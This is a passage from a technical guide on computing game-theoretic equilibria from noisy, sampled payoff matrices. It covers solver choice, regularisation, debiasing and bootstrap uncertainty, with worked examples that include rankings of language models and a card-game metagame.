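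The corresponding theorem for Nash equilibria fails with three players, as Solan's game showed. That game doesn't contradict Viossat's theorem because it has correlated equilibria other than (Top, Left, West) even before any payoff changes. For example, a mediator can draw each of the six outcomes other than (Top, Left, West) and (Bottom, Right, East) with probability 1/6, and no player gains by disobeying.

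A unique Nash equilibrium is not enough for the theorem in two-player games either. Viossat cites a 3×3 game by Moulin and Vial in which the only Nash equilibrium gives each player 1. A mediator who draws the six off-diagonal outcomes with equal probability gives each player 3/2, and this is also a correlated equilibrium. The theorem also does not extend to a fixed number of corners greater than one. In another of Viossat's games, the polytope has three corners, but a small change to one outcome's payoffs changes that number to two or six, depending on the direction of the change.

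Like its counterpart for Nash equilibria, the theorem doesn't give a bound on how close the games must be. So an analyst who finds only one correlated equilibrium in Â still needs the probability ranges described above.

### How often the equilibrium is unique

Viossat notes that the correlated equilibrium is unique in almost all two-player zero-sum games, and in every game that repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies reduces to a single outcome. In other games, whether it is unique depends on how far the players' interests agree.

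*On the Dimensions of Correlated Equilibrium Polytopes of Generic Games* (Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal, 2026) describes the set of correlated equilibria in generic games, which exclude exact ties and certain other coincidences among the payoffs. In a generic 2×2 game, this set is either a single point, as in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, or a solid with five corners, as in the coordination game. If all eight payoffs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the equilibrium is unique with probability 7/8. In the remaining 1/8 of games, both players want to match or both want to mismatch. Analysts often use correlated equilibrium for such games, so 7/8 may overstate how often the equilibrium is unique in their work.

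Draisma and colleagues prove that larger generic games also have only two cases. After the analyst deletes every strategy that no correlated equilibrium recommends, the polytope of the remaining game is either a single point or has the largest possible dimension. Independent, continuous errors in every payoff make Â generic with probability 1. In the game with payoffs of 100, the estimated polytope is therefore a point or a solid, even though the true equilibria form a segment.

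### Loosening the constraints and spreading the probability

A strictly concave objective, such as entropy, prevents the solver from switching corners. The entropy of a distribution z over joint actions a is −Σ z(a) ln z(a), which is higher when the probability is more evenly spread. The maximum-entropy equilibrium is unique because if two equilibria tied for the highest entropy, their average would also be an equilibrium and would have even higher entropy.

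Entropy doesn't help when the polytope collapses, because it can't choose a distribution that the constraints exclude. The remedy is to add slack, which means allowing a small positive gain from disobeying. For each player, the analyst can require

Σₖ maxₗ Σₒ z(k, o) [û(l, o) − û(k, o)] ≤ 2τ,

with an upper limit in place of the unknown τ. The left side is the player's total gain in Â from the best switch after each recommendation. To keep the constraints linear, the solver can assign each recommendation its own allowance and require the allowances to add up to at most 2τ. Every true equilibrium then remains feasible, meaning that it satisfies the constraints.

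Positive slack makes the set of feasible distributions vary continuously with the payoffs again. Moving any feasible distribution slightly towards an exact equilibrium of Â gives one that stays feasible after a small enough payoff change. The ε-equilibria of a zero-sum game vary continuously for the same reason. The feasible distribution with the highest entropy is unique, so it also moves continuously.

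The simplest illustration has one player choosing between two strategies, where the first appears to pay h more than the second. With τ = 0.01, the slack is 0.02:

| Estimated h | Probability of first strategy, exact | With slack and entropy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| −0.06 | 0 | 0.33 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.06 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.80 |

If the strategies are exactly tied, the estimated gap is at most 0.02, and the solver always splits the probability equally. In other cases, the answer can still change noticeably. For example, raising the estimated gap from 0.04 to 0.06 moves a sixth of the probability.

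A slack of 2τπ(k) for each recommendation is right for calculating probability ranges, but here it would bring back the jump. In the one-player example, it would permit the worse strategy with any probability when the gap is at most 2τ and forbid it when the gap is larger.

A separate allowance of 2τ for every constraint gives a continuous solution, but it is far too loose in a large table. Suppose the payoffs are win rates and each of two players has 14 strategies. The uniform distribution recommends each strategy 1/14 of the time, so switching away from one recommended strategy can gain at most about 0.071. If 2τ is at least that large, the solver returns the uniform distribution whatever the results were. Under the earlier Hoeffding limit, this would happen with fewer than about 3,500 games per entry. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* gives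 the general threshold, which is the largest gain that any single switch offers under the uniform distribution. Once the allowance reaches it, the uniform distribution is the solution.

### What the repair gives up

With slack, a player's total gain from disobeying in the true game can be as high as 4τ, up from 2τ for an exact solution of Â. The support also stops being informative, because positive slack always allows a solution in which every joint action has some probability. Maximum entropy selects such a solution, so even strictly dominated strategies get some weight.

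Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria*, rely on the same property to compute the solution. They show that each joint action's probability is proportional to

exp(−Σ λ × gain from switching),

where each constraint has its own weight λ ≥ 0, which is positive only if the constraint holds with equality. An exponential is never zero, so this formula needs changes when the solution excludes some joint actions. Ortiz and colleagues point out that allowing a small gain ε > 0 avoids the difficulty.

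Spreading the probability can also reduce the players' payoffs. In the coordination game with e near zero, the distribution with the highest entropy plays all four outcomes equally often, and each player earns about 0.5, half of what they would get at either pure equilibrium. *Turbocharging Solution Concepts* (Marris, Gemp and colleagues, 2022) therefore combines entropy with total payoff in a single objective. With a weight of 2 on total payoff and 1 on entropy, each matching outcome has probability 0.491 at e = 0, and each player earns 0.98. As e rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the probability of (B, B) rises only from 0.481 to 0.501, whereas maximising total payoff alone would move it from 0 to 1. A larger weight on payoff makes the change steeper.

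The Gini objective, 1 − Σ z(a)², is another strictly concave choice. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* proposes it because maximising it is a quadratic program, which is easier to solve than maximising entropy. The solution can also give some joint actions a probability of exactly zero.

### Tightening the constraints instead

Someone who will send recommendations to self-interested players may prefer to tighten the constraints. If obeying k beats every alternative by at least 2τπ(k) in Â, no player gains by disobeying k in the true game. But the tightened constraints may have no solution. In matching pennies, the only correlated equilibrium leaves both players indifferent, so any tightening rules it out. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) tightens the constraints as far as possible and selects the strictest equilibrium. It uses coarse correlated equilibria,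 in which players must decide whether to obey before they hear their recommendation.

Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination*, tested a probabilistic version. They tightened each constraint by qσπ(k), where σ is the standard deviation of the error in a player's gain from switching, and q sets the confidence level (q is about 1.28 for 90%). In their simulation, three queues of aircraft competed for two landing sites, which gave 64 joint actions. They ran 100 trials with different noise levels, drew 100 sets of errors in each, and compared the tightened solution with one that ignored the noise.

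At intermediate confidence levels, tightening the constraints reduced the realised cost by 30–35%. At very high levels the cost rose again, because the constraints excluded too many good distributions. Tightening probably helps this much because a linear objective often selects a corner where some player is indifferent, and even a small unfavourable error then makes disobeying worthwhile.

An earlier airport simulation from the same group, *Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria* (2026), found less benefit. Six airlines received recommendations about which aircraft should leave the gate. With a solver that mixed pure Nash equilibria and ignored the noise, at least one airline disobeyed in 10–20% of trials. Allowing for the noise reduced this rate to nearly zero, but average delay costs were about the same.

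Neither simulation reproduces the errors in an estimated payoff matrix. Both add the same random error to a player's gain from every switch, including a switch and its reverse. Payoff errors can't do that, because an error that raises the estimated gain from switching from A to B lowers the estimated gain from switching from B to A by the same amount. The results support tightening as a way to keep players obedient, but they don't measure how much a distribution computed from sampled payoffs would change.

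Tests of the smoother objectives have mostly avoided sampling error. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* calculated its payoffs exactly to isolate the solver's contribution. Marris and colleagues also used exact payoffs to test a neural network that approximates equilibria, but one of their results shows that a solution can have negligible regret and still differ from the target distribution. When tested on 16×16 games, a network trained on 8×8 games produced valid coarse correlated equilibria, with an average violation of 0.0000. However, on average about 11% of the probability was misplaced relative to the maximum-entropy equilibrium that the network was supposed to find.

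## Choosing a solver and a selection rule

If a payoff matrix has more than one equilibrium, two correct solvers can return different ones, because most solvers stop at the first equilibrium they reach.

### Why correct solvers disagree

When h = 0 in the game [[h, 0], [0, 1]], every mixture of the two rows is optimal for the row player. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, moves between corners of the set of allowed solutions and stops at an optimal corner, so here it gives Row 1 a probability of 0 or 1.

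Interior-point methods approach the optimum from inside the set. According to Güler's *Degeneracy in interior point methods*, many converge to the analytic centre of the optimal solutions. This is the point that maximises the product of all the quantities the program keeps non-negative, leaving out any that are zero at every optimum. If Row 1 has probability p, these quantities are p, 1 − p and the surplus over the game's value when the opponent plays Right, which is also 1 − p. The product p(1 − p)² is largest at p = 1/3. Adding an exact copy of the Right column would contribute another factor of 1 − p and move the answer to 1/4, although the game is essentially the same. Some packages finish an interior-point run with a "crossover" step that moves to a corner, so the crossover setting can also change which solution is returned.

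Gambit is a free package of game solvers. Its linear-programming solver returns only one corner of the set of equilibria, according to Gambit's *Equilibrium computation*. A slower method, `enummixed`, lists all the corners for a two-player game.

The Lemke–Howson algorithm, which also handles two-player games that are not zero-sum, follows a path from an artificial starting point to an equilibrium. The user chooses a pure strategy, called the initially dropped label, which determines the path. Varga (2012), in *Finding all equilibria reachable by Lemke-Howson*, notes that different labels can lead to different equilibria. In the coordination game where both players receive 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, dropping either player's label for A leads to (A, A), and dropping either player's label for B leads to (B, B). No label leads directly to the mixed equilibrium. Varga proposes restarting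 from one equilibrium with a label that led to another, which finds the mixed equilibrium in this game. In some games, the algorithm cannot reach every equilibrium even with these restarts.

Payoffs from a strategy that isn't played in any equilibrium can also change the algorithm's path. Suppose the row player has a third strategy, C, which always pays −1, and the column player receives 0.51 from A and 0.50 from B against it. If the algorithm starts with the label for C, it first finds the column player's best reply to C, which is A, and ends at (A, A). If sampling error reverses those two payoffs, it ends at (B, B), even though the equilibria haven't changed.

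Support enumeration tries combinations of supports one at a time. With three or more players, Gambit's version starts with the combinations that contain the fewest strategies, so an analyst who stops at the first equilibrium will usually get a pure one if there is one. When several supports have the same size, the order of the rows and columns can determine which equilibrium is found first.

Fictitious play, by contrast, stops at an approximate solution. In each round, each player chooses a best reply to the opponent's average play so far. In a zero-sum game these averages approach the set of equilibria, but can take many rounds to get close. Suppose h = 0.01 and both players start with their second strategy. The row player's average probability of Row 1 is 0 after 100 rounds, about 0.49 after 200 and about 0.90 after 1,000, compared with 0.990 in the exact solution. Neither player's regret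 exceeds 0.01 at any of these points, so a program that stops when regret falls to 0.01 could return any of these mixtures.

In a zero-sum game, players can safely take their strategies from different solvers, because any equilibrium strategy of one player is a best reply to any equilibrium strategy of the other. In the coordination game, both strategies have to come from the same solution, because if the row player takes A from one solver and the column player takes B from another, both receive nothing.

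When a payoff matrix has several equilibria, an explicit selection rule makes the choice among them reproducible. For vote matrices, Ma and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, which is the one closest to an even split. At h = 0 this rule gives each row a probability of 1/2, but like any tie-breaking rule it doesn't remove the jump there. Agreement between exact solvers isn't evidence that the sampling error is small, because at h = 0.01 they all return 0.990 even if the error in h is larger than h.

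### Rounding and tie tolerances

Win rates are counts divided by the number of games, so exact ties are more common than they would be with continuous payoffs. If two programs each have an even chance of winning every game, their observed win rates after 100 games each will match about 5.6% of the time. Rounding the table to two decimals before solving it creates more ties.

Games with such ties are often degenerate, meaning that some mixture has more pure best replies than it has strategies in its support. Nashpy's *Handle Degenerate games*, a documentation page for a Python package, gives this zero-sum example:

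| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The column player plays each of the first two columns with probability 1/2. The row player plays Row 1 with probability 1/2 and can divide the other half between Rows 2 and 3 in any way, because they are identical. Nashpy's support enumeration and vertex enumeration both find only the two solutions that give that half entirely to Row 2 or entirely to Row 3, but in opposite orders. A script that keeps the first result would mix Row 1 with Row 2 under one method and with Row 3 under the other. Lemke–Howson fails, returning 1/3 for each row and no valid mixture for the column player.

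Rounding can break ties as well as create them. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly larger than 0.3, so two averages that should be equal can differ in the seventeenth decimal place. Solvers therefore treat differences below a threshold as zero. Nashpy's default threshold for support enumeration is 10⁻¹⁶, and linear-programming packages often use about 10⁻⁷.

A tie tolerance acts like extra payoff error. If a solver treats any difference below t as a tie, its answer may be correct only for a matrix in which the two tied payoffs have each changed by up to t/2. Rounding the entries to two decimals can likewise add up to 0.005 to τ. A tolerance of 10⁻⁷ is negligible compared with the sampling error, but in a degenerate game it can still determine which corner the solver returns.

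An absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁷ is looser when payoffs are expressed in millions of dollars than when the same payoffs are expressed in dollars. Gambit avoids this by setting its regret tolerance as a fraction of the payoff range, 10⁻⁸ by default. Some of its solvers can also use exact fractions, which removes rounding error but not sampling error. According to Gambit's manual, this is generally slower.

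Setting the tie tolerance as high as the sampling error would move the jump in the solver's answer without removing it. The solver would treat near-ties as ties, but its answer would still change abruptly when a gap crossed the tolerance.

### Regularised equilibria

A regularised equilibrium removes the jump by rewarding players for spreading their probability. Let H(x) be the entropy of the mixture x, and let w be a positive weight. In a zero-sum game with matrix A, the row player chooses x to maximise

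x·Ay + wH(x) − wH(y),

and the column player chooses y to minimise it. As *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains, this problem has exactly one solution. If uᵢ is the expected payoff of row i against y, row i has probability

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/w) / Σₖ exp(uₖ/w).

The column player's probabilities have the same form, with the signs of the payoffs reversed. This solution is the logit quantal response equilibrium. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it in 1995 to describe people in experiments, who tend to choose better strategies more often but don't always choose the best one.

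For the game [[h, 0], [0, 1]], let p be the probability of Row 1 and q the probability of Left. The two conditions are

p/(1 − p) = exp((hq − (1 − q))/w),

q/(1 − q) = exp(((1 − p) − hp)/w).

With w = 0.1 and h = 0.01, the solution is p = 0.506 and q = 0.993. Against that q, Row 1 earns 0.0099 and Row 2 earns 0.0075. The difference of 0.0024 is small compared with w, so the row player divides the probability almost equally between the two rows. When h changes to −0.01, p falls only to 0.464, whereas in the exact solution it falls from 0.990 to 0.

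| Entropy weight w | Row 1 at h = 0.01 | Row 1 at h = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0.990 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.985 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.1 | 0.506 | 0.464 |
| 1 | 0.413 | 0.410 |

Applying the two formulas repeatedly is a simple way to compute the solution, but it converges only if w is large enough. The constant in the title of *Softmax is $1/2$-Lipschitz* (2025) implies that it is sufficient for w to be above half the payoff matrix's spectral norm, which is 0.5 here. The iteration also converges at w = 0.1 but not at w = 0.001, where the analyst needs a more careful method.

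Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, write the formula with a precision parameter λ, which equals 1/w, and point out that its units are one over payoff. If every payoff is multiplied by 100, w must also be 100 times larger to give the same solution, so a weight means little without the payoff scale.

They also describe using logit equilibrium as a selection rule. Any limit of a sequence of logit equilibria as w approaches zero is a Nash equilibrium. Gambit's `logit` solver starts from uniform play and follows the solution as w falls. At h = 0 it would approach probability 1/2 on each row, whereas an interior-point method gives 1/3 and 2/3. But a solver that goes all the way to the limit returns an exact equilibrium, so the jump reappears.

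Outside zero-sum games, an entropy term with positive weight may not give a unique solution. In the coordination game, uniform play is the only logit equilibrium when w is at least 0.5, but below that there are three. Following the path from uniform play selects one of them. At w = 0.1, the path leads to a solution with almost all the probability on B if both players receive 1.02 at (B, B) instead of 1, and almost all on A if they receive 0.98. As with correlated equilibria, the analyst needs another rule for choosing between distant solutions.

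### How far the regularised solution can move

Ma and colleagues prove a bound for vote matrices, which are antisymmetric. A regulariser Ω is a function of a mixture that the player wants to keep small. It has strength κ if its gradient satisfies

(∇Ω(p) − ∇Ω(q))·(p − q) ≥ κ‖p − q‖²

for all mixtures p and q. One example is κ/2 times the sum of squared probabilities. In a symmetric game both players use the same solution, so let p be the regularised equilibrium of A, p̂ that of Â, and d = p̂ − p.

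Since p is optimal for A, moving from p towards p̂ cannot help. Similarly, moving from p̂ towards p cannot help in Â. This gives

(Ap − ∇Ω(p))·d ≤ 0,

(Âp̂ − ∇Ω(p̂))·(−d) ≤ 0.

Adding the two lines and using the strength of the regulariser gives

κ‖d‖² ≤ (Âp̂ − Ap)·d = ((Â − A)p)·d + (Âd)·d.

The last term is zero because Â is antisymmetric: each entry's contribution cancels that of its mirror image. What remains is at most the size of (Â − A)p times the size of d. Dividing by κ‖d‖ gives

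‖p̂ − p‖ ≤ ‖(Â − A)p‖ / κ.

The solution moves by at most the payoff change divided by the strength of the regulariser. Errors in a column contribute to that change in proportion to the column's probability under p, so errors in columns with zero probability have no effect.

With entropy, distance is most conveniently measured by the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. On this measure, entropy with weight w has strength w and the payoff change is at most τ, so the absolute changes add up to at most τ/w. The share of probability that moves between strategies is at most τ/(2w). With squared probabilities and Euclidean distance, the distance is at most τ√k/κ for k strategies.

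The proof also works for other zero-sum games if the analyst joins the two players' mixtures into one list, because the terms that involve both players then cancel in the same way. With entropy, the absolute changes in both players' mixtures add up to at most 2τ/w. In the worked example, h changes by 0.02 and w is 0.1, so the limit is 0.4, and the actual total is 0.09. In games that are not zero-sum, these terms need not cancel, which is why the equilibrium of the coordination game can still jump.

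Ma and colleagues also give a two-model example that shows how the strength compares with the number of votes. Suppose voters prefer the first model by a margin of ε. Without a regulariser, the first model gets all the probability if ε is positive and none if it is negative. With squared probabilities, its share is

1/2 + ε/(2κ),

until ε reaches κ, where the share reaches 1. Ma and colleagues use κ = 0.01 to analyse votes from LM Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena. With this strength, a preference of 50.5% to 49.5% is already enough to give one model everything. The data contain 17,480 comparisons of 15 models, or about 166 per pair, so the standard error of a pair's average margin can be nearly 0.08. Their fitted models share information between pairs and prompts, which may reduce the error. But for a single pair with that many votes, a strength of 0.01 would do little to prevent sampling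 error from changing the winner.

### The price and the choice of weight

A regularised equilibrium is biased even with perfect data. If h is exactly 0.01, the correct probability of Row 1 is 0.990, but with w = 0.1 the computed probability stays at 0.506 no matter how many runs the analyst adds.

The bias also has a limited cost in regret. Each player maximises expected payoff plus w times entropy. Entropy lies between 0 and ln k for k strategies, so switching can raise the expected payoff by at most w ln k. In the true game, the regret of a regularised equilibrium of Â is therefore at most

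2τ + w ln k.

For the worked game with exact data, this limit is 0.069 at w = 0.1, and the larger of the two actual regrets is about 0.004.

*Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) proves a similar result for a class of coordination games, with a regret bound proportional to the weight. It also notes that the choice of regulariser can determine which equilibrium of the original game the solution is close to. The analyst can therefore choose a regulariser that favours a particular kind of equilibrium. Ma and colleagues, for example, add the cost of running each AI model to the regulariser, which favours the cheaper of two equally good models.

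Increasing the weight makes the solution more stable but increases the possible regret. For a vote matrix with 14 models and τ = 0.01, the guarantees are:

| Entropy weight w | Most probability that can move | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 5% | 0.28 |

A weight w about the size of τ keeps the bias in regret similar to the unavoidable 2τ, but it gives only a weak guarantee about the probabilities. If the probabilities matter, w should be several times τ. As the data accumulate, the analyst can lower w in proportion to the square root of τ. Both w and τ/w then approach zero, and so do the bias and the sampling error. Sixteen times as many runs would cut τ to a quarter and halve both w and the limit on movement.

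Solving again with half the regularisation weight w shows how much the regulariser affects the answer. In the worked game at h = 0.01, the probability of Row 1 rises from 0.506 to 0.731 to 0.985 as w falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001. Anyone who reports one of these probabilities also has to report w.

As with correlated equilibria, an entropy regulariser gives every strategy some probability, while a squared-probability regulariser can leave a strategy at exactly zero. Both give a program more total probability if it is duplicated. If two programs are tied, each gets half the probability. Adding a copy of one gives each of the three entries a third, which raises the copied program's total to two thirds.

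Ma and colleagues tested regulariser strengths of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on simulated preferences. They measured exploitability (the most an opponent could win against the computed mixture) and how accurately the method found the true winners. Neither changed noticeably up to 0.01. Both were slightly worse above that, although accuracy improved slightly between 0.1 and 1. Ma and colleagues attribute this improvement to a smaller support, but that seems unlikely because a stronger penalty on squared probabilities spreads probability over more strategies. A strength of zero did as well as 0.01, so the test suggests that small regularisers are harmless but doesn't show that they improve accuracy.

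### Debiasing the payoffs

A regulariser limits how far an error can move the solution, but it doesn't correct a bias in Â. Such a bias is likely when the analyst fills missing entries with a fitted model's predictions. Ma and colleagues want a separate equilibrium for each prompt, although each voter compares only a few AI models. What they call the plug-in method puts the predictions straight into the matrix, so prediction errors become errors in the payoffs.

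Their alternative uses two fitted models. One predicts the average vote m for a given pair and prompt, where a vote Z is 1, −1 or 0 for a tie. The other predicts the probability e that a voter sees that pair. For each record, the corrected value is

m + (S/e)(Z − m),

where S is 1 if the voter saw the pair and 0 otherwise. The second term uses the actual votes to correct the prediction, and dividing by e makes up for the pairs that voters didn't see.

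Suppose the true average vote is 0.10 but the first model predicts 0.20. Voters see the pair 5% of the time, and the second model estimates 6%. The correction then averages

(0.05/0.06) × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.083,

so the corrected payoff averages 0.117. The error has fallen from 0.10 to 0.017. In general, it equals the error in m multiplied by the relative error in e, so if either model is exactly right the bias disappears. This is what it means for errors in the fitted models to matter only at second order: halving both errors reduces the bias to about a quarter. When the method combines rankings of different groups of models in a nonlinear way, there is also a term in the square of the first model's error.

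The correction can make individual records noisy. With e = 0.05, it multiplies the difference between a vote and its prediction by 20. Ma and colleagues therefore smooth the corrected values over prompts by fitting another model to them. They also use cross-fitting, which means the models that correct a record were not trained on it. The method assumes that every relevant pair has some chance of appearing and that, for a given prompt, whether a pair appears is unrelated to how people would vote on it.

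The method's second stage, orthogonal equilibrium learning, trains a network to map each prompt directly to a mixture, with regularised exploitability as the loss. Near a regularised equilibrium, this loss grows with the square of the payoff error. If the errors in both fitted models are of size r, the plug-in method adds a term of order r² to the loss, and debiasing reduces that term to order r⁴.

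The improvement was small when Ma and colleagues tested the method on ten language models with 8,742 prompts and on five driving agents with 256 settings, using votes sampled from three judges. F1 measures how well a method finds the true winners, and a perfect score is 1.

| Test | Method | Exploitability | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Debiased | 0.380 | 0.300 |
| Language models | Plug-in | 0.398 | 0.287 |
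| Driving agents | Debiased | 0.066 | 0.708 |
| Driving agents | Plug-in | 0.068 | 0.713 |

For the driving agents, the differences are within the reported variation. For the language models, an exploitability of 0.380 means the best opponent would win about 69% of the votes if there were no ties. So the computed mixtures were still far from equilibrium, and debiasing removed only a small part of the error.

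### When players see different noisy games

Kiekintveld and Wellman (2008), in *Selecting Strategies Using Empirical Game Models*, tested how well players do when they choose strategies based on noisy payoffs. Each player received a separate noisy copy of the same game and used an algorithm to choose a strategy. The true payoffs then determined the score.

Kiekintveld and Wellman used games with two players, four strategies each and payoffs between 0 and 1. They had 2,500 games in each of three classes: random payoffs, common interests and constant-sum. In one version, they added independent normal errors to every payoff. In another, they showed each player the exact payoffs for some of the 16 outcomes and replaced the rest with the average, 0.5.

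The first test compared two simple algorithms on the random games with normal errors. One finds the pure outcome that looks most stable in the player's copy and plays the player's strategy from that outcome. The other ignores the opponent's payoffs and chooses a best reply to uniformly random play. Kiekintveld and Wellman excluded the 612 games without a pure equilibrium, leaving 1,888. They report the same pattern with those games included.

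Without errors, two players who both used the equilibrium algorithm averaged about 0.83, and a player who switched to the other algorithm, which replies to random play, received about 0.67. For errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games* (Kiekintveld's 2008 thesis) reports an average of 0.76 for two equilibrium players and 0.66 for two players who replied to random play. Above a standard deviation of roughly 0.2, replying to random play gave a higher payoff whichever algorithm the opponent used.

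A standard error of 0.2 corresponds to about six games per entry when the two programs are equally strong. The threshold is that high because these payoffs were spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. If the same payoffs were compressed to win rates between 0.4 and 0.6, the threshold would be 0.04, which takes about 156 games per entry to reach.

Part of the loss comes from failures to coordinate. Kiekintveld describes a game with two good equilibria in which both players do disastrously if they choose different ones. If each player picks the equilibrium with the higher estimated total payoff, even slight noise in their estimates can cause this mismatch. An analyst who computes both players' strategies from a single matrix avoids this problem.

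The main comparison added three algorithms that predict a distribution of the opponent's play and choose a best reply to it. The first gives more probability to pure outcomes with lower regret, the second mixes an approximate Nash equilibrium with uniform play, and the third uses logit equilibrium. Each has a parameter that controls how spread out its prediction is. Kiekintveld and Wellman chose the most stable setting for each algorithm at each noise level, and the best predictions became more spread out as the noise increased.

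They then measured how much a player could gain by switching to another algorithm when both players used the same one. When both used logit equilibrium, a player could almost never gain by switching, across all three classes and both kinds of uncertainty. Logit equilibrium's advantage was greatest at moderate noise levels. Kiekintveld's thesis repeated the comparison with 10,000 games per class and found the same overall result.

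The exception was constant-sum games with little noise, where players could gain by switching from logit to the second algorithm. These games often have only mixed equilibria, but the logit algorithm plays a best reply to its prediction, and that reply is normally a pure strategy. An opponent can therefore exploit it even when the algorithm predicts the opponent's mixture perfectly.

The experiment is good evidence that players should account for noise when each has separate estimates, as when tournament teams run their own simulations. It covers only small games and a handful of algorithms, with parameters tuned to a known noise level, and it measures payoffs, not distance from the true equilibrium. The results support using the logit mixture to predict what opponents will do. They don't show that its probabilities are more accurate than those of the estimated Nash equilibrium, because the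 players never used the mixture itself.

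## Resampling the matrix and reporting the uncertainty

The bounds in earlier sections allow for the largest errors that the data permit, so they are often several times the actual regret. Resampling the recorded payoffs shows how typical errors would affect the computed equilibrium. The usual method is the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. If a payoff is the average of 100 runs, the analyst draws 100 results at random from those runs, returning each one before the next draw. Some runs then appear several times and others not at all, so the new average typically differs from the old one by about one standard error. Doing this for every cell gives a resampled matrix.

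An analyst can keep the computed strategies fixed and recalculate their regret in each of many resampled matrices. This estimates how much a player could gain in the true game by switching to another strategy. Alternatively, the analyst can solve each resampled matrix and record how the solution varies.

The two procedures can give very different impressions of the same data. Take the game [[h, 0], [0, 1]], with h estimated at 0.01 and a standard error of 0.01 in every entry. If the players keep the computed mixtures, the row player's regret is below about 0.023 in 95% of the resampled matrices. If the analyst instead solves each matrix again, Row 1's probability falls from 0.990 to 0 in 24% of them. The computed strategy is therefore fairly safe to play, although the estimates are too imprecise to determine which row it should favour.

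### Recalculating the regret of fixed strategies

Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman (2014), in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games*, developed the procedure that keeps the strategies fixed. It has four steps:

1. Resample the runs behind every payoff and average them to get a new matrix.
2. In that matrix, calculate the most that any player could gain by switching away from the computed strategies.
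3. Repeat the first two steps many times.
4. Take the 95th percentile of these regrets as an upper bound on the regret in the true game.

The solver runs only once, before the first step.

Resampling has to keep payoffs from the same run together because their errors can be correlated. Suppose two players both mix strategies A and B equally. Testing whether A does better than B against this mixture involves subtracting B's payoff against A from A's payoff against B, and both are estimated from the same runs. If chance always raises one payoff by as much as it lowers the other, the standard error of their difference is twice that of either payoff. Resampling them separately would make it only √2 times as large, so this part of the error would look almost 30% too small. If chance raises or lowers both payoffs together, separate resampling makes the error look too large.

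Wiedenbeck and colleagues resample whole runs by drawing run numbers. If they draw run 17, all of its payoffs go into the new averages. When every cell uses the same random conditions, the analyst draws one set of run numbers for the whole matrix.

The bound was tested on three classes of games. The random games had four players, four strategies and payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. In the congestion games, five players chose among three options whose payoffs fell as more players chose them. The third class came from a credit network simulator with six players and six strategies, and the full set of recorded runs served as the true game. For each setting of the first two classes, 1,000 true games were generated. Equilibria were then computed from small samples to check how often the true regret was below the nominal 95% bound.

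| Game | Samples per payoff | Pure equilibria | Mixed equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 92.4% | 95.1% |
| Random | 100 | 94.7% | 95.5% |
| Congestion | 10 | 92.8% | 96.6% |
| Congestion | 100 | 97.2% | 94.1% |
| Credit network | 10 | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| Credit network | 100 | 97.1% | 92.7% |

The random and congestion games in this table have normally distributed noise. With two-peaked noise, coverage in the random games ranged from 93.5% to 95.7%.

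A bound can be accurate and still too high to be useful. In the random games with ten samples per payoff, the bound was about 34 for pure equilibria and 26 for mixed ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. With 100 samples per payoff, it fell to 1.5 for pure equilibria and 6.3 for mixed ones.

Wiedenbeck and colleagues know of no theory that guarantees this coverage, and they found it less reliable with very few samples. The figures for the random and congestion games are averages over many games, so coverage in a particular game could be worse. Still, the bound did well under several kinds of noise, and it is usually much easier to meet than one based on Hoeffding's inequality.

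A mixed equilibrium depends on ties in expected payoff, and almost any resampling breaks them, so even a true mixed equilibrium would have positive regret in nearly every resampled matrix. It is therefore a mistake to count how often the regret is exactly zero, as an earlier method did.

### Solving every resampled matrix

The analyst solves each resampled matrix with the same solver, settings and selection rule, so that changes in method don't add to the variation caused by sampling error. For each strategy, the analyst records the share of solutions that give it positive weight (its inclusion frequency) and the range that contains the middle 95% of its weights.

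The analyst also has to decide what to resample. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 methods of producing agents that negotiate over how to divide a set of goods. They simulated 20,000 negotiations for each pair of agents, so the sampling error in each payoff was small. But training the same method again with a different random seed can produce an agent that negotiates quite differently, so they used ten seeds per method and resampled the seeds. Resampling only the negotiations would have left out the uncertainty that comes from having only ten training runs per method.

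Li and Wellman built and solved a million resampled matrices. Their results depended on which equilibrium they used, so they always looked for the one with the highest entropy.

### A card game with fourteen decks

*From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (Ramos and Soria, 2026) solves a game based on tournament records from the Pokémon Trading Card Game. Players choose a deck before the tournament starts, and the payoff is the deck's win rate against the opponent's deck, with a tie counting as a third of a win. The data cover 14 types of deck at tournaments with at least 50 players in January and February 2026. The most popular type, Dragapult Dusknoir, made up 15.5% of all decks, but its average win rate against the 14 types was only 46.7%.

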